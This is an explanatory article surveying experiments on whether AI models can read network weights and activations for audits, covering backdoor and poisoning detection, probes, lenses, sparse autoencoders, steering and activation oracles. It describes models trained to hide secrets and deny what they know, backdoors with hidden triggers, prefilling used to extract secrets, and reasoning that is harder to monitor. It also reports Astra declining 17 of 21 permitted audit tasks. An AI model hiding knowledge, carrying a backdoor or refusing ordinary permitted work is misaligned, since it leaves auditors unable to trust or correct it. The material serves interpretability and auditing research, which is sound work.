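The debate began with *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026), in which four MIT researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and asked which game the network played. Astra had no tools and could not run the network. It correctly answered, with 99 percent confidence, that the game was Breakout, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen bounces a ball at bricks.

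Other experiments in the report let Astra do much more. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) sorts them by what Astra could do. The table follows that sorting for five of them, with some trial counts from *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026).

| Task | Weights | What Astra could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | Read | 4 of 4 correct |
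| Name the shape a network draws | about 24,000 | Read | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair the controller of a simulated car | about 172,000 | Read, with a recording of one failure | From 0 of 256 successful attempts to 1,024 of 1,024 |
| Find the parts of a small language model that copy earlier text | 7.2 million | Compute | All found in 3 of 3 models |
| Improve a language model at mathematics | about 800 million | Compute and run | Test score up from 7.9% to 48.1% |

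Reading the weights alone worked only on the small networks. The last result attracted the most attention, but Astra reached it by writing programs and testing the model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Goedecke (2026) reports in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that Astra wrote pairs of texts with and without such loops, measured which weights contributed to the difference, and reduced those weights until the loops became rarer. He argues that a competent human researcher would have done the same. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) replaced most of Astra's eight-hour search with a standard optimisation method that took a couple of minutes and changed an eighth as many weights.

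The model's published documentation had already warned about the loops, so an auditor would have learned of the fault without examining the weights, although fixing it required access to them.

### Reading mostly the first layer

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the reading tests within days (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each table, both models did no better than chance, so they had been using the arrangement of the weights rather than guessing a popular game.

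Smaller models were less reliable. Goworek and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, the laptop-sized model that Willison had reported interpreting weights. It identified the right game in 50 of 132 attempts (38%), still well above its 17 of 116 (15%) on shuffled weights.

The first layer contained most of the information the models needed. Each of its weights corresponds to one square of a ten-by-ten board and one kind of object. The prompt included the names of these kinds, such as "agent" and "obstacles". If a kind of object never appears in a square during training, that input provides no signal, so its weights stay close to their small starting values. The large weights therefore show where objects appear. Goedecke used three lines of code to combine the 32 weights from each input into one number and plot the results, and the Breakout paddle is visible as a bar along the bottom row. Reordering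 the units or reversing their signs does not change the combined numbers, so these symmetries do not affect the plot.

Astra can apparently draw such pictures without code. In *What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026), it received the colour values of a small image as a plain list, without the image's width or height, and correctly guessed that the image was a playing card, probably the jack of spades.

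Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could read more than a layout by training networks on three games that the MIT team had not used. One was Whac-A-Mole with nine holes. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. In an earlier network, which had trained for less time and used only six holes, it found exactly those six. But it wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action. In another game, a spaceship shoots at an asteroid falling towards it. Astra described the asteroid's path almost perfectly but missed that the ship was firing. An auditor would usually care more about the rules a network has learned than about where objects appear.

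How a network was made also affects how readable it is. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to write weights for a Breakout-playing network from scratch, and only 815 of the network's 20,486 numbers are nonzero. Goworek and colleagues gave that network to Astra and Opus 5.5, which could analyse the weights with code but not run the network. Each translated it into an ordinary program that chose the same move in all 49,189 situations tested. But the models that regulators want to inspect are all trained, and training makes nearly every weight nonzero and spreads the computation across them.

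### Local arithmetic and familiar answers

Image classifiers are harder to interpret because the same square can show different things in different images. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5, without tools, the full weights of networks with about 125,000 parameters. The prompts did not name the images or the categories.

One kind of layer keeps a running statistic that starts at 1 and, on nearly constant signals, shrinks by a tenth with each training step. In a network that Ahmed had stopped very early, Opus 5.5 found values near 0.73, which is about 0.9³, and correctly concluded that training had lasted about three steps. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photos in ten categories, it noticed that the weights into the last layer divide the ten outputs into two groups, which correspond to the four vehicle categories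 and the six animal categories.

Opus 5.5 then named the categories from memory. Ahmed tested this by moving the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which doesn't change how the network works. Opus 5.5 found the group of four in its new place but assigned the names in the usual CIFAR-10 order, and it interpreted nine pairs of categories, all incorrectly. Another network classified satellite images of land with 99.57 percent accuracy. Opus 5.5 identified it as a classifier of animal photos, with 70 percent confidence, and labeled the output for trees "frog".

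Ahmed found no sign that the model had followed a signal from the input through the middle layers to the output. According to its answers, it read the first and last layers closely and only sampled those in between. The evidence is limited, because Ahmed ran most tests once, used a single model, and never asked it to calculate an output for a specific input. The naming errors still matter to anyone who receives a file of weights, because the weights do not contain the names of the network's outputs. The recipient needs documentation to know whether output 4 means "frog", "trees" or "refuse the loan".

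### Weight Oracles

Training might make a language model better at reading weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model to predict a tiny transformer's output from its weights and an input. The transformers had one layer and about 2,000 weights, and each training step used a new one, so the model could not memorise them.

The reader first had to compute a whole block at once, and its accuracy stuck at 45 percent because it had learned to guess the answer from the block's input and was not using the block's weights. A transformer adds each block's output to its input, and the input alone is enough to guess the answer 45.1 percent of the time.

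Kabra and colleagues then split the calculation into steps. The reader did the five multiplications by weights, one at a time, and ordinary code did everything in between. Accuracy on unseen transformers rose to 99.0 percent. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to use raw weights correctly but struggles to chain the operations together. An ordinary program can do both exactly, so someone who has a model's weights doesn't need a language model to simulate that model.

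Kabra and colleagues think a second version, which answers questions about a network without simulating it, is more useful. They trained it on transformers with harmless defects, such as dead units or oversized weights, and then tested it on transformers with a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces a chosen output whenever a trigger appears in the input. In pairs of one backdoored and one clean transformer, it gave the backdoored one the higher suspicion score 93 percent of the time for the most conventional backdoors, and 81 percent of the time across four kinds of backdoor, some of them designed to escape detection. Simple statistical tests did as well on the backdoors they suited but no better than chance on others.

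False alarms would make the detector hard to use. At a setting that caught 94 percent of the conventional backdoors, it also flagged 20 percent of the clean transformers. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged models would have one. Kabra and colleagues also expect that feeding in all the weights will take too much computation beyond a few million parameters.

### Liu and Yang's simulated clinical networks

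In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave the same reader the same network with and without its weights, which none of the experiments above did. They used networks whose correct description they knew in advance. They simulated groups of 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain, a type of stroke, and trained tanh networks to predict who would die within a month. The main networks had 20 inputs. Ten were clinical facts such as age and hypertension, and ten were invented laboratory values from 0 to 10, named l₁ to l₁₀, about which medical knowledge could give no hints.

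In most of the simulated groups, the researchers planted one extra relationship between the laboratory values and the risk of death. They expressed risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. The two relationships were:

threshold: 0.9·max(l₃ − 6, 0)

interaction: 1.6·σ(l₅)·σ(l₈), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(x−5)))

The threshold raises the risk only when l₃ is above 6, and the interaction raises it only when l₅ and l₈ are both high. Some networks learned a half-strength version, and others had no planted relationship and were included to check for false alarms.

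Astra had to explain each network and write a surrogate model of it. It had either the weights in the prompt and no tools, a calculator that held the weights and could run the network, or a calculator that returned only the network's predictions. A planted relationship counted as recovered if its effect in the surrogate had the right direction and at least half the size of its effect in the network. The table shows how often Astra succeeded with the standard one-sentence instruction for the runs without tools. A dash marks a combination that Liu and Yang did not test.

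| Weights | No tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 6 of 6 | – | – |
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, Astra became unreliable at 3,457 weights. It recovered the threshold in all three runs but the interaction in only one, and its estimates of the interaction ranged from zero to more than twice the true size. Astra wrote that it could not do all the calculations it had planned, so it had calculated the slopes at a single middle value of each input and extended them in straight lines. The slopes were correct, but a straight-line formula cannot represent that l₅ matters only when l₈ is also high.

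The symmetries were not the obstacle, because Astra found the same relationships at nearly the same strengths after Liu and Yang reordered the units of two 105-weight networks and reversed the signs of half of them.

With a calculator, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. The estimated effects were between 0.85 and 1.11 times their true size. Having the weights made no measurable difference. On the largest network, the estimates were 0.98 to 1.08 times the true size with the weights and 0.97 to 1.04 times with predictions only.

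The researchers also tested a task closer to a real audit. They trained a network of 209 weights on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. The network underestimated the risk for this group, which made up about 4 percent of patients. With a calculator, Astra identified the group almost exactly in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. In six runs on a network trained on correct records, it raised one false alarm, in a run with the weights. A simple script that used only predictions found the group in under a second, but it put the age limit at 70, and Liu and Yang had designed it knowing what kind of group to look for.

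Astra's results depended on its instructions as well as its tools. Without a calculator and with the standard instruction, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, usually because it considered the question impossible to answer exactly. With an added paragraph telling it to choose a reasonable interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. Someone who saw only the refusals might have concluded that the weights were unreadable.

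Repairing a network is the only task that requires its weights, and Astra did worst at it. Liu and Yang gave Astra the longer instruction, with no stated tolerance for error, and asked it to raise the risk for one group by a fixed amount and leave everyone else's unchanged. In all three runs, Astra raised every patient's risk by half that amount, which minimised the largest error for any patient but was not what they had asked for. With a calculator and a stated tolerance, it came close, but a script did slightly better.

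Even an accurate description of a network can mislead people about patients. Networks that had learned the threshold on l₃ also linked l₃ to other laboratory values in ways that did not hold in the simulated population. Three networks trained on different samples of the same patients shared these false links, so comparing the networks did not expose them. Astra reported the false links as accurately as the planted relationships, and only someone with the patient data could have told them apart.

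### From twenty inputs to a language model

Liu and Yang's result depends on how easy their networks were to query. The networks had at most 20 inputs, and their predictions changed smoothly as the inputs changed. A random sample of 5,000 patients would include about 200 from the group with missing deaths. Limiting queries can change the outcome. Liu and Yang cite a study of small radiotherapy-planning networks in which a reader with few queries and no calculator did worse than one who had the weights.

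A language model has far too many possible inputs to cover in this way. gpt-oss-120b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so there are about 10⁵³ possible ten-token texts. If a backdoor responds to just one of the 8 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, random queries will almost certainly miss it. Having the weights should be an advantage over querying, since whatever makes the backdoor work is somewhere in the file.

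Goworek and colleagues tested whether a poisoned model can be identified from its weights alone. They used pairs of language models with 190 million parameters. In each pair, one model had been poisoned during training so that it produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra, which could read the weights as text but could not run code, had to pick out the poisoned model. It succeeded in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples had been present throughout training. When they came only at the end, it succeeded in 7 of 10, which could be luck.

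Astra never found the keyword or described what the model would do. In the first case, its evidence was that a few rare tokens had changed from their starting values in only one of the models. These changes probably came from the gibberish, which included such tokens. In the second case, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early. Astra also knew that exactly one of the two models was poisoned and could compare it with a clean one. Real auditors seldom have these advantages.

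The same difficulty appears in *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a set of 42 tasks on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. The benchmark reorders and rotates the weights so that AI models cannot rely on remembered positions. On tasks that involve reading weights without running the network, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 out of 1 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. In another group of tasks, the models had to tell whether a network lacked an ability or had it in a blocked form. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly the same as random guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. An auditor faces this problem when a model fails a test for a dangerous skill, since the skill may be absent or only suppressed.

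Takehi and colleagues asked Astra, as an auditor might, which of two versions of Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with whatever the user said. Astra could analyse the weights with code, but it failed in all four attempts. The researchers then let it choose up to 16 texts and see the attention patterns they produced, though not the models' replies, and it picked the right model in all three pairs. Maier points out that this would happen by chance one time in eight. Attention patterns are activations, so even this modest success required running the models.

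## What activations show and how they are read

Someone who receives a model's activations gets a list of numbers for each token at each layer. For gpt-oss-120b, a conversation of 1,000 tokens would produce about 104 million numbers, or roughly 200 megabytes at two bytes each. None of the numbers has a label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call such lists "opaque to a human reader" in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

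To read activations, a recipient needs something else as well, such as a set of examples with known answers, part of the model's weights, or a second network trained on activations from the same model. Most reading methods work on the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer adds to and passes to the next.

### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates whether an activation vector carries one chosen property, such as whether the user is asking about money. It computes

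p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector. Training the probe sets the values of w, a list of numbers the same length as h, and the constant b. The product w·h multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

Suppose that a model's vectors had only three numbers, and that a probe for money had learned w = (1.0, −0.5, 0.8) and b = −1.2. For a token with h = (0.6, −1.0, 2.0), the calculation is

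w·h + b = 0.6 + 0.5 + 1.6 − 1.2 = 1.5

Since σ(1.5) is 0.82, the probe gives an 82 percent chance that the user is asking about money. For another token with h = (0.6, 1.0, 0.5), the sum is −0.7 and the probability is 33 percent.

To train the probe, a researcher collects the model's activations on many texts with known answers, then adjusts w and b until the probe assigns high probabilities to the correct answers. Training needs little computing power and doesn't require access to the model's weights. But someone has to run the model on these texts, so an outsider needs either an interface that returns activations or a developer willing to process the outsider's texts. The refused loan applicant, with activations from a single application, would have too little data to train a probe.

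A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained 20 copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, a game in which the player knows a hidden word, such as "leaf" or "moon", but must not say it. Probes identified the hidden word almost perfectly, even from replies to unrelated requests. However, activations from the same copies appeared in both the probes' training and test data, so the probes may have learned to recognise each copy rather than the word.

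Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present. The model may compute something and never use it.

### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the output matrix, which normally turns the last layer's vector into logits, and applies it early, to the vector from a middle layer ℓ:

logits = W_out · norm(h_ℓ)

W_out is the output matrix, and "norm" is the rescaling that the model always applies before multiplying by it. The result is a ranked list of tokens, roughly those the model would output next if it stopped at layer ℓ. If the later layers of a model playing Taboo suppress the word "moon", the word may still appear near the top of the lens's list at a middle layer.

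The method requires no training and only one part of the weights, although that part is large, with about 579 million numbers in gpt-oss-120b.

The logit lens can only return single tokens, so it can't express "the user is probably a teenager pretending to be an adult". The middle layers may also arrange information differently from the last one. Bersia and Gaintseva found that direct readings mostly reflected features common to all assistant replies. They therefore subtracted the original model's average activations from those of the Taboo-playing copy on the same prompts, and applied the lens to the difference. This worked well when the copies were giving hints. For copies trained to refuse, some readings were close to chance when the copies were refusing or answering unrelated requests. The subtraction also requires both versions of the model, and an outsider may have only one.

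Newer lenses replace the direct shortcut with gradients, which estimate how a middle layer's numbers affect what comes later. One, the Jacobian lens, averages gradients over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, so their improved version largely discards the groups of activations that produce poor readings and filters out spurious tokens. These steps make the lens more reliable, but they also make its list of words depend partly on its makers' decisions about what counts as noise.

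### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. An encoder first computes how active each feature is, and a decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from those numbers:

f = ReLU(W_e·h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d·f + b_d

Training adjusts both steps to make the following sum as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σfᵢ

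The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the activity of all the features and so pushes most of them to zero. A higher value of the constant λ leaves fewer features to read but makes the reconstruction worse.

The autoencoder identifies features only by number. To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the texts on which the feature is most active and writes a description, such as "legal contracts". Because labeling is a separate step, it can go wrong even if the autoencoder is good.

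Training an autoencoder takes activations from a large amount of text, so for a closed model only the developer can normally do it. For some open models, outsiders can download one. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, chose Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B for their experiments partly for this reason. They also had to decide which of the active features were worth reading. They gave each feature a score:

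score = average activation × log(1/d)

where d is the share of tokens on which the feature is active in ordinary text. A feature that is active on 1 token in 100 has its activation multiplied by 4.6, while one that is active on half of all tokens has it multiplied by 0.7. The formula favours unusual features, which are more likely to say something about the case at hand.

The features leave out whatever the decoder fails to rebuild. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much this mattered by considering what happens when the rebuilt vectors replace the real ones in a language model. With the best autoencoders of that time, the model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the gaps are unpredictable. If an auditor finds no active feature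 for deception, the reason may be that the autoencoder has no such feature.

### Steering

Steering changes the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is a direction and α is the strength of the push. In the three-number example, taking v = w and α = −1 changes h from (0.6, −1.0, 2.0) to (−0.4, −0.5, 1.2), and the probe's estimate drops from 82 to 40 percent. The arithmetic guarantees that drop, so the informative result is whether the model's reply also changes, for instance by no longer treating the question as one about money. If it does, the direction plays a part in producing the reply, which a probe alone cannot establish.

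This requires giving the recipient a running model and permission to alter its calculation partway through, so stored activations are no use. The European Commission can request this kind of access when it asks to "modify the system state".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to test whether Claude Opus 4.6 plans its rhymes in advance. Given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers then built a vector pointing from "rabbit" towards "mouse" and added it only at the line break. When the vector was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, so the activations at the line break do influence the word that ends the next line. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

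### Decoders that answer in words

The methods so far return a probability, a list of tokens or a list of features. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs to work as follows:

1. Run the target model on a text and save the activation vectors from one layer.
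2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer's number, one placeholder token per saved vector, and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. While the oracle processes the placeholders, add one saved vector to its activations at each of them.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The third step is a form of steering. If hᵢ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and vᵢ is the saved vector, the new activation is

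hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖

which rescales the saved vector to the same length as the activation it joins.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, so training it requires that model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the target model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required predicting the words just before or after the saved activations. Training took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for a 70-billion-parameter model. Anyone with stored activations from the target model can then question the oracle, if its owner lets them.

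Oracles need training questions with known answers, but nobody knows the full content of an activation. A natural language autoencoder can be trained without such answers. One language model, the verbaliser, describes the activation in text, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error. In work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the reconstructions recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

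Both kinds of decoder produce fluent text even when they are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracle to express uncertainty, and it often guesses. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence is a poor indicator of whether its answer is correct.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists three more problems with oracles: they invent details, give answers too vague to check, and sometimes just reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that. In the last case, someone who already has the text learns nothing new. Even after extra training on narrow tasks, the paper's oracles did no better than simple linear probes.

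Repeating the question helps filter out invented answers. On a Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle gave the right word 46.6 percent of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only answers that came up at least eight times, 94.3 percent of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4 percent of cases had such an answer.

An auditor who receives only an oracle's written answers can also miss information in its logits. Asked whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, one oracle was right only half the time, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But ranking the cases by how far the logit for "Yes" exceeded the logit for "No" put a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83 percent of the time.

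### Models trained to keep a secret

Activations are most useful when a model's text leaves something out. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. To test whether activations can reveal what the text omits, researchers need models whose secrets they already know.

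Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model to keep a secret. The first played Taboo with a secret word, such as "gold". The second gave advice suited to a woman, or to a man, while denying that it knew the user's gender. The third followed, but never revealed, instructions hidden in its prompt in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. A smaller language model acted as auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from a conversation and the output of one reading method.

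On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The researchers then took the same readings from the original models, before the secret training. These didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor, except with the Base64 instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. This control makes the result convincing because it shows that the useful signal came from the secret, not the method. The signal was not always clear, since a relative of the logit lens sometimes returned words for both genders. Lists of tokens helped more than descriptions of features, which tended to be too broad.

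Black-box methods did better when the prompts asked for the secret directly. The most effective was prefilling, in which the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In a variant, the model continued the user's message instead of its own. These methods revealed the secret gender and the hidden instructions more than 90 percent of the time. Hardly anything worked on Taboo at first, but prefilling worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language, because the training had mainly suppressed the English word.

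The white-box methods had a disadvantage here because a model can refuse to reveal a word without computing it, which leaves no trace of the word in the activations. Whoever chooses the inputs therefore influences what disclosed activations can reveal. Prefilling requires no access to internals, but ordinary chat windows do not allow it, so an auditor would have to ask for an interface that does. Developers should find that much easier to grant than access to activations.

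Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on the same three kinds of model. It outperformed the best earlier white-box methods at finding the Taboo word (21 percent against 4 percent) and on the hidden instructions (59 percent against 52 percent). It matched or beat the best black-box method in two of the three settings and did worse in the third.

In another test, the researchers trained models on biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave a model only the words "My name is" and a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food or sport. The oracle was right about 14 percent of the time for the open-weight models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open-weight models gave the right answer more than 80 percent of the time when asked directly. The oracle did extract facts that were not in the prompt, but nobody would use it for facts that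 a model states freely. Karvonen and colleagues also note that simple prompting works well for detecting when a model has made something up.

All these secrets came from brief extra training, which may make them unusually easy to read. In an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo models almost entirely on the game. The white-box methods worked unrealistically well, so the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Bersia and Gaintseva used less or none, and the best oracle in their study found the hidden word 94 percent of the time in one setting. The amount of unrelated training may explain much of the gap between that figure and 21 percent, although the two studies also used different models and prompts. A trait that emerges gradually over a full training run could be even harder to find.

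### Why labels are interpretations

A description of an activation depends on several choices that the reader may not see, including which layer the activation came from. When given a single layer, Bauer and colleagues' oracles worked best about 62 percent of the way through Qwen3-8B, and they did better still with five neighbouring layers at once. A recipient who gets activations from only one layer has to rely on whoever picked it.

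Another is the decoder's training data. Bersia and Gaintseva expected an oracle trained on activations from a particular Taboo-playing copy to become an expert on that copy, but they found the opposite. The table shows how often different oracles found the hidden word in copies that were trained only on the game and would give hints.

| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
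|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different hidden word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same hidden word | 35% | 51% |

Probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to report it, so the oracle had received the information but did not use it in its answer. A plausible explanation is that the oracle had learned to ignore the word because it left a trace in every training example but didn't help answer the training questions. The effect was smaller in copies trained to refuse, which were harder for all the oracles to read.

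A developer would naturally train an oracle on its finished model, and such an oracle could overlook a trait that affects everything the model does. An auditor would do better with an oracle trained on an earlier version, if the developer is willing to provide one.

Natural language autoencoders depend on a third choice, the model that writes the descriptions used to start their training. Claude writes these by guessing from a passage of text what a model reading it might represent. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* had Claude write false descriptions instead. After full training on Qwen2.5-7B, 99.3 percent of the resulting autoencoder's claims were implausible, yet it recovered 68 percent of the variation in the activations, nearly as much as the 70 percent recovered by a normal one.

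The normal autoencoder was not much better. Only 7.6 percent of its claims were plausible at the end of training, down from 21 percent at the start. The descriptions usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly, which may have given the reconstructor enough information. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that a description is true.

Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and larger models do better. The same study gives Anthropic's figures for its autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6. The autoencoder's claims about themes were plausible 64 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for claims about named people or things and 24 percent for claims about other details. So Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for repeated themes and check them by other means.

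In one such check, researchers investigated why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it switched, so the researchers examined the training data. They found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies, which confirmed what the descriptions suggested. An outside auditor with the same descriptions but no access to the training data could not have confirmed it.

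Some critics have more fundamental objections. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Its title refers to a study in which a brain scanner appeared to detect social emotions in a dead fish. *Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) argues that the whole field mistakes statistical artefacts for real things inside the model.

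The second claim is hard to reconcile with the rhyme experiment, where changing the activations altered the output in the predicted direction. The first is a practical warning. Anyone who relies on a description of an activation can respond to it by applying the same method to an untrained network, or to a version of the model that lacks the trait. Cywiński and colleagues did the latter, which takes little work for anyone who has the other version.

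### Whether single neurons are readable

These problems would matter less if people could read activations without a trained decoder. The best candidates for reading this way are neurons, the hidden units of the small network inside each layer, like h₁ and h₂ in the lender's model. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation.

Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons. Anthropic (2023) described many of them as "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to use each neuron for several concepts. Sparse autoencoders were an attempt to separate those concepts.

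In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers had misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the neuron for cats and cars, for example, responds to a V shape that both share. Other neurons seem confused because the set of things they respond to has expanded step by step. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

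Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if one counts positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. He warns that the 90 percent figure is rough, because it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

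*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a neuron's description predicts when it responds. The researchers gave a language model the description of a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and asked it whether the neuron would respond to a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time, but the comparison was with random text, which is easy to tell apart from a passage on a specific topic such as Colorado. The researchers also set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in Qwen's expert blocks to zero, which increased Qwen's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

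Anthropic's researchers reached a partly similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. A neuron can still make the same contribution for unrelated subjects. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. Its existing automatic label describes when the neuron is active and does not mention "John". Neurons may therefore be readable, while many of their published labels describe when they are active instead of what they add.

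Researchers still disagree. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, also from Anthropic, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) hold the older view that each neuron serves several features, depending on the context. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings.

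The number of neurons also makes activations hard to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their prediction error within the same 2.9 percent. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. Even if every neuron had an accurate label, a person could not read 286,000 labels for each token. They would need software to select and summarise the labels, and the result would depend partly on that software, as it does with other decoders.

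If Turner and colleagues are right, raw activations are of little use to outsiders without the weights or a decoder, so a request for activations should include one or the other. It should also include enough access to check the decoder's output.

If Cammarata is right, a table of neuron activations with a list of labels could be informative on its own. The recipient would have to ask for neuron activations specifically, because the residual stream mixes the neurons' contributions together. Someone with the model would still have to run it on a large amount of text to write the labels. But outsiders with modest access could check a label by predicting which passages would activate a neuron, submitting them, and seeing whether it responded. This is currently easiest with open models. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside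 the leading companies knows whether the findings hold for those companies' closed models.

Trained decoders would still be useful even if neurons were readable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A probe is probably still the better tool for an auditor with one yes-or-no question and enough labelled examples.

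## Whether auditors find more with internal access

Reading a model's activations accurately helps an auditor only if it leads to faults the auditor would otherwise have missed. When Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than black-box access, they had few direct comparisons to draw on. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had relied on queries and some documentation. They therefore based their argument on a survey of what each technique could do. Since then, several groups have planted faults in models and counted how many of them auditors find with different kinds of access.

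### Three claims for white-box access

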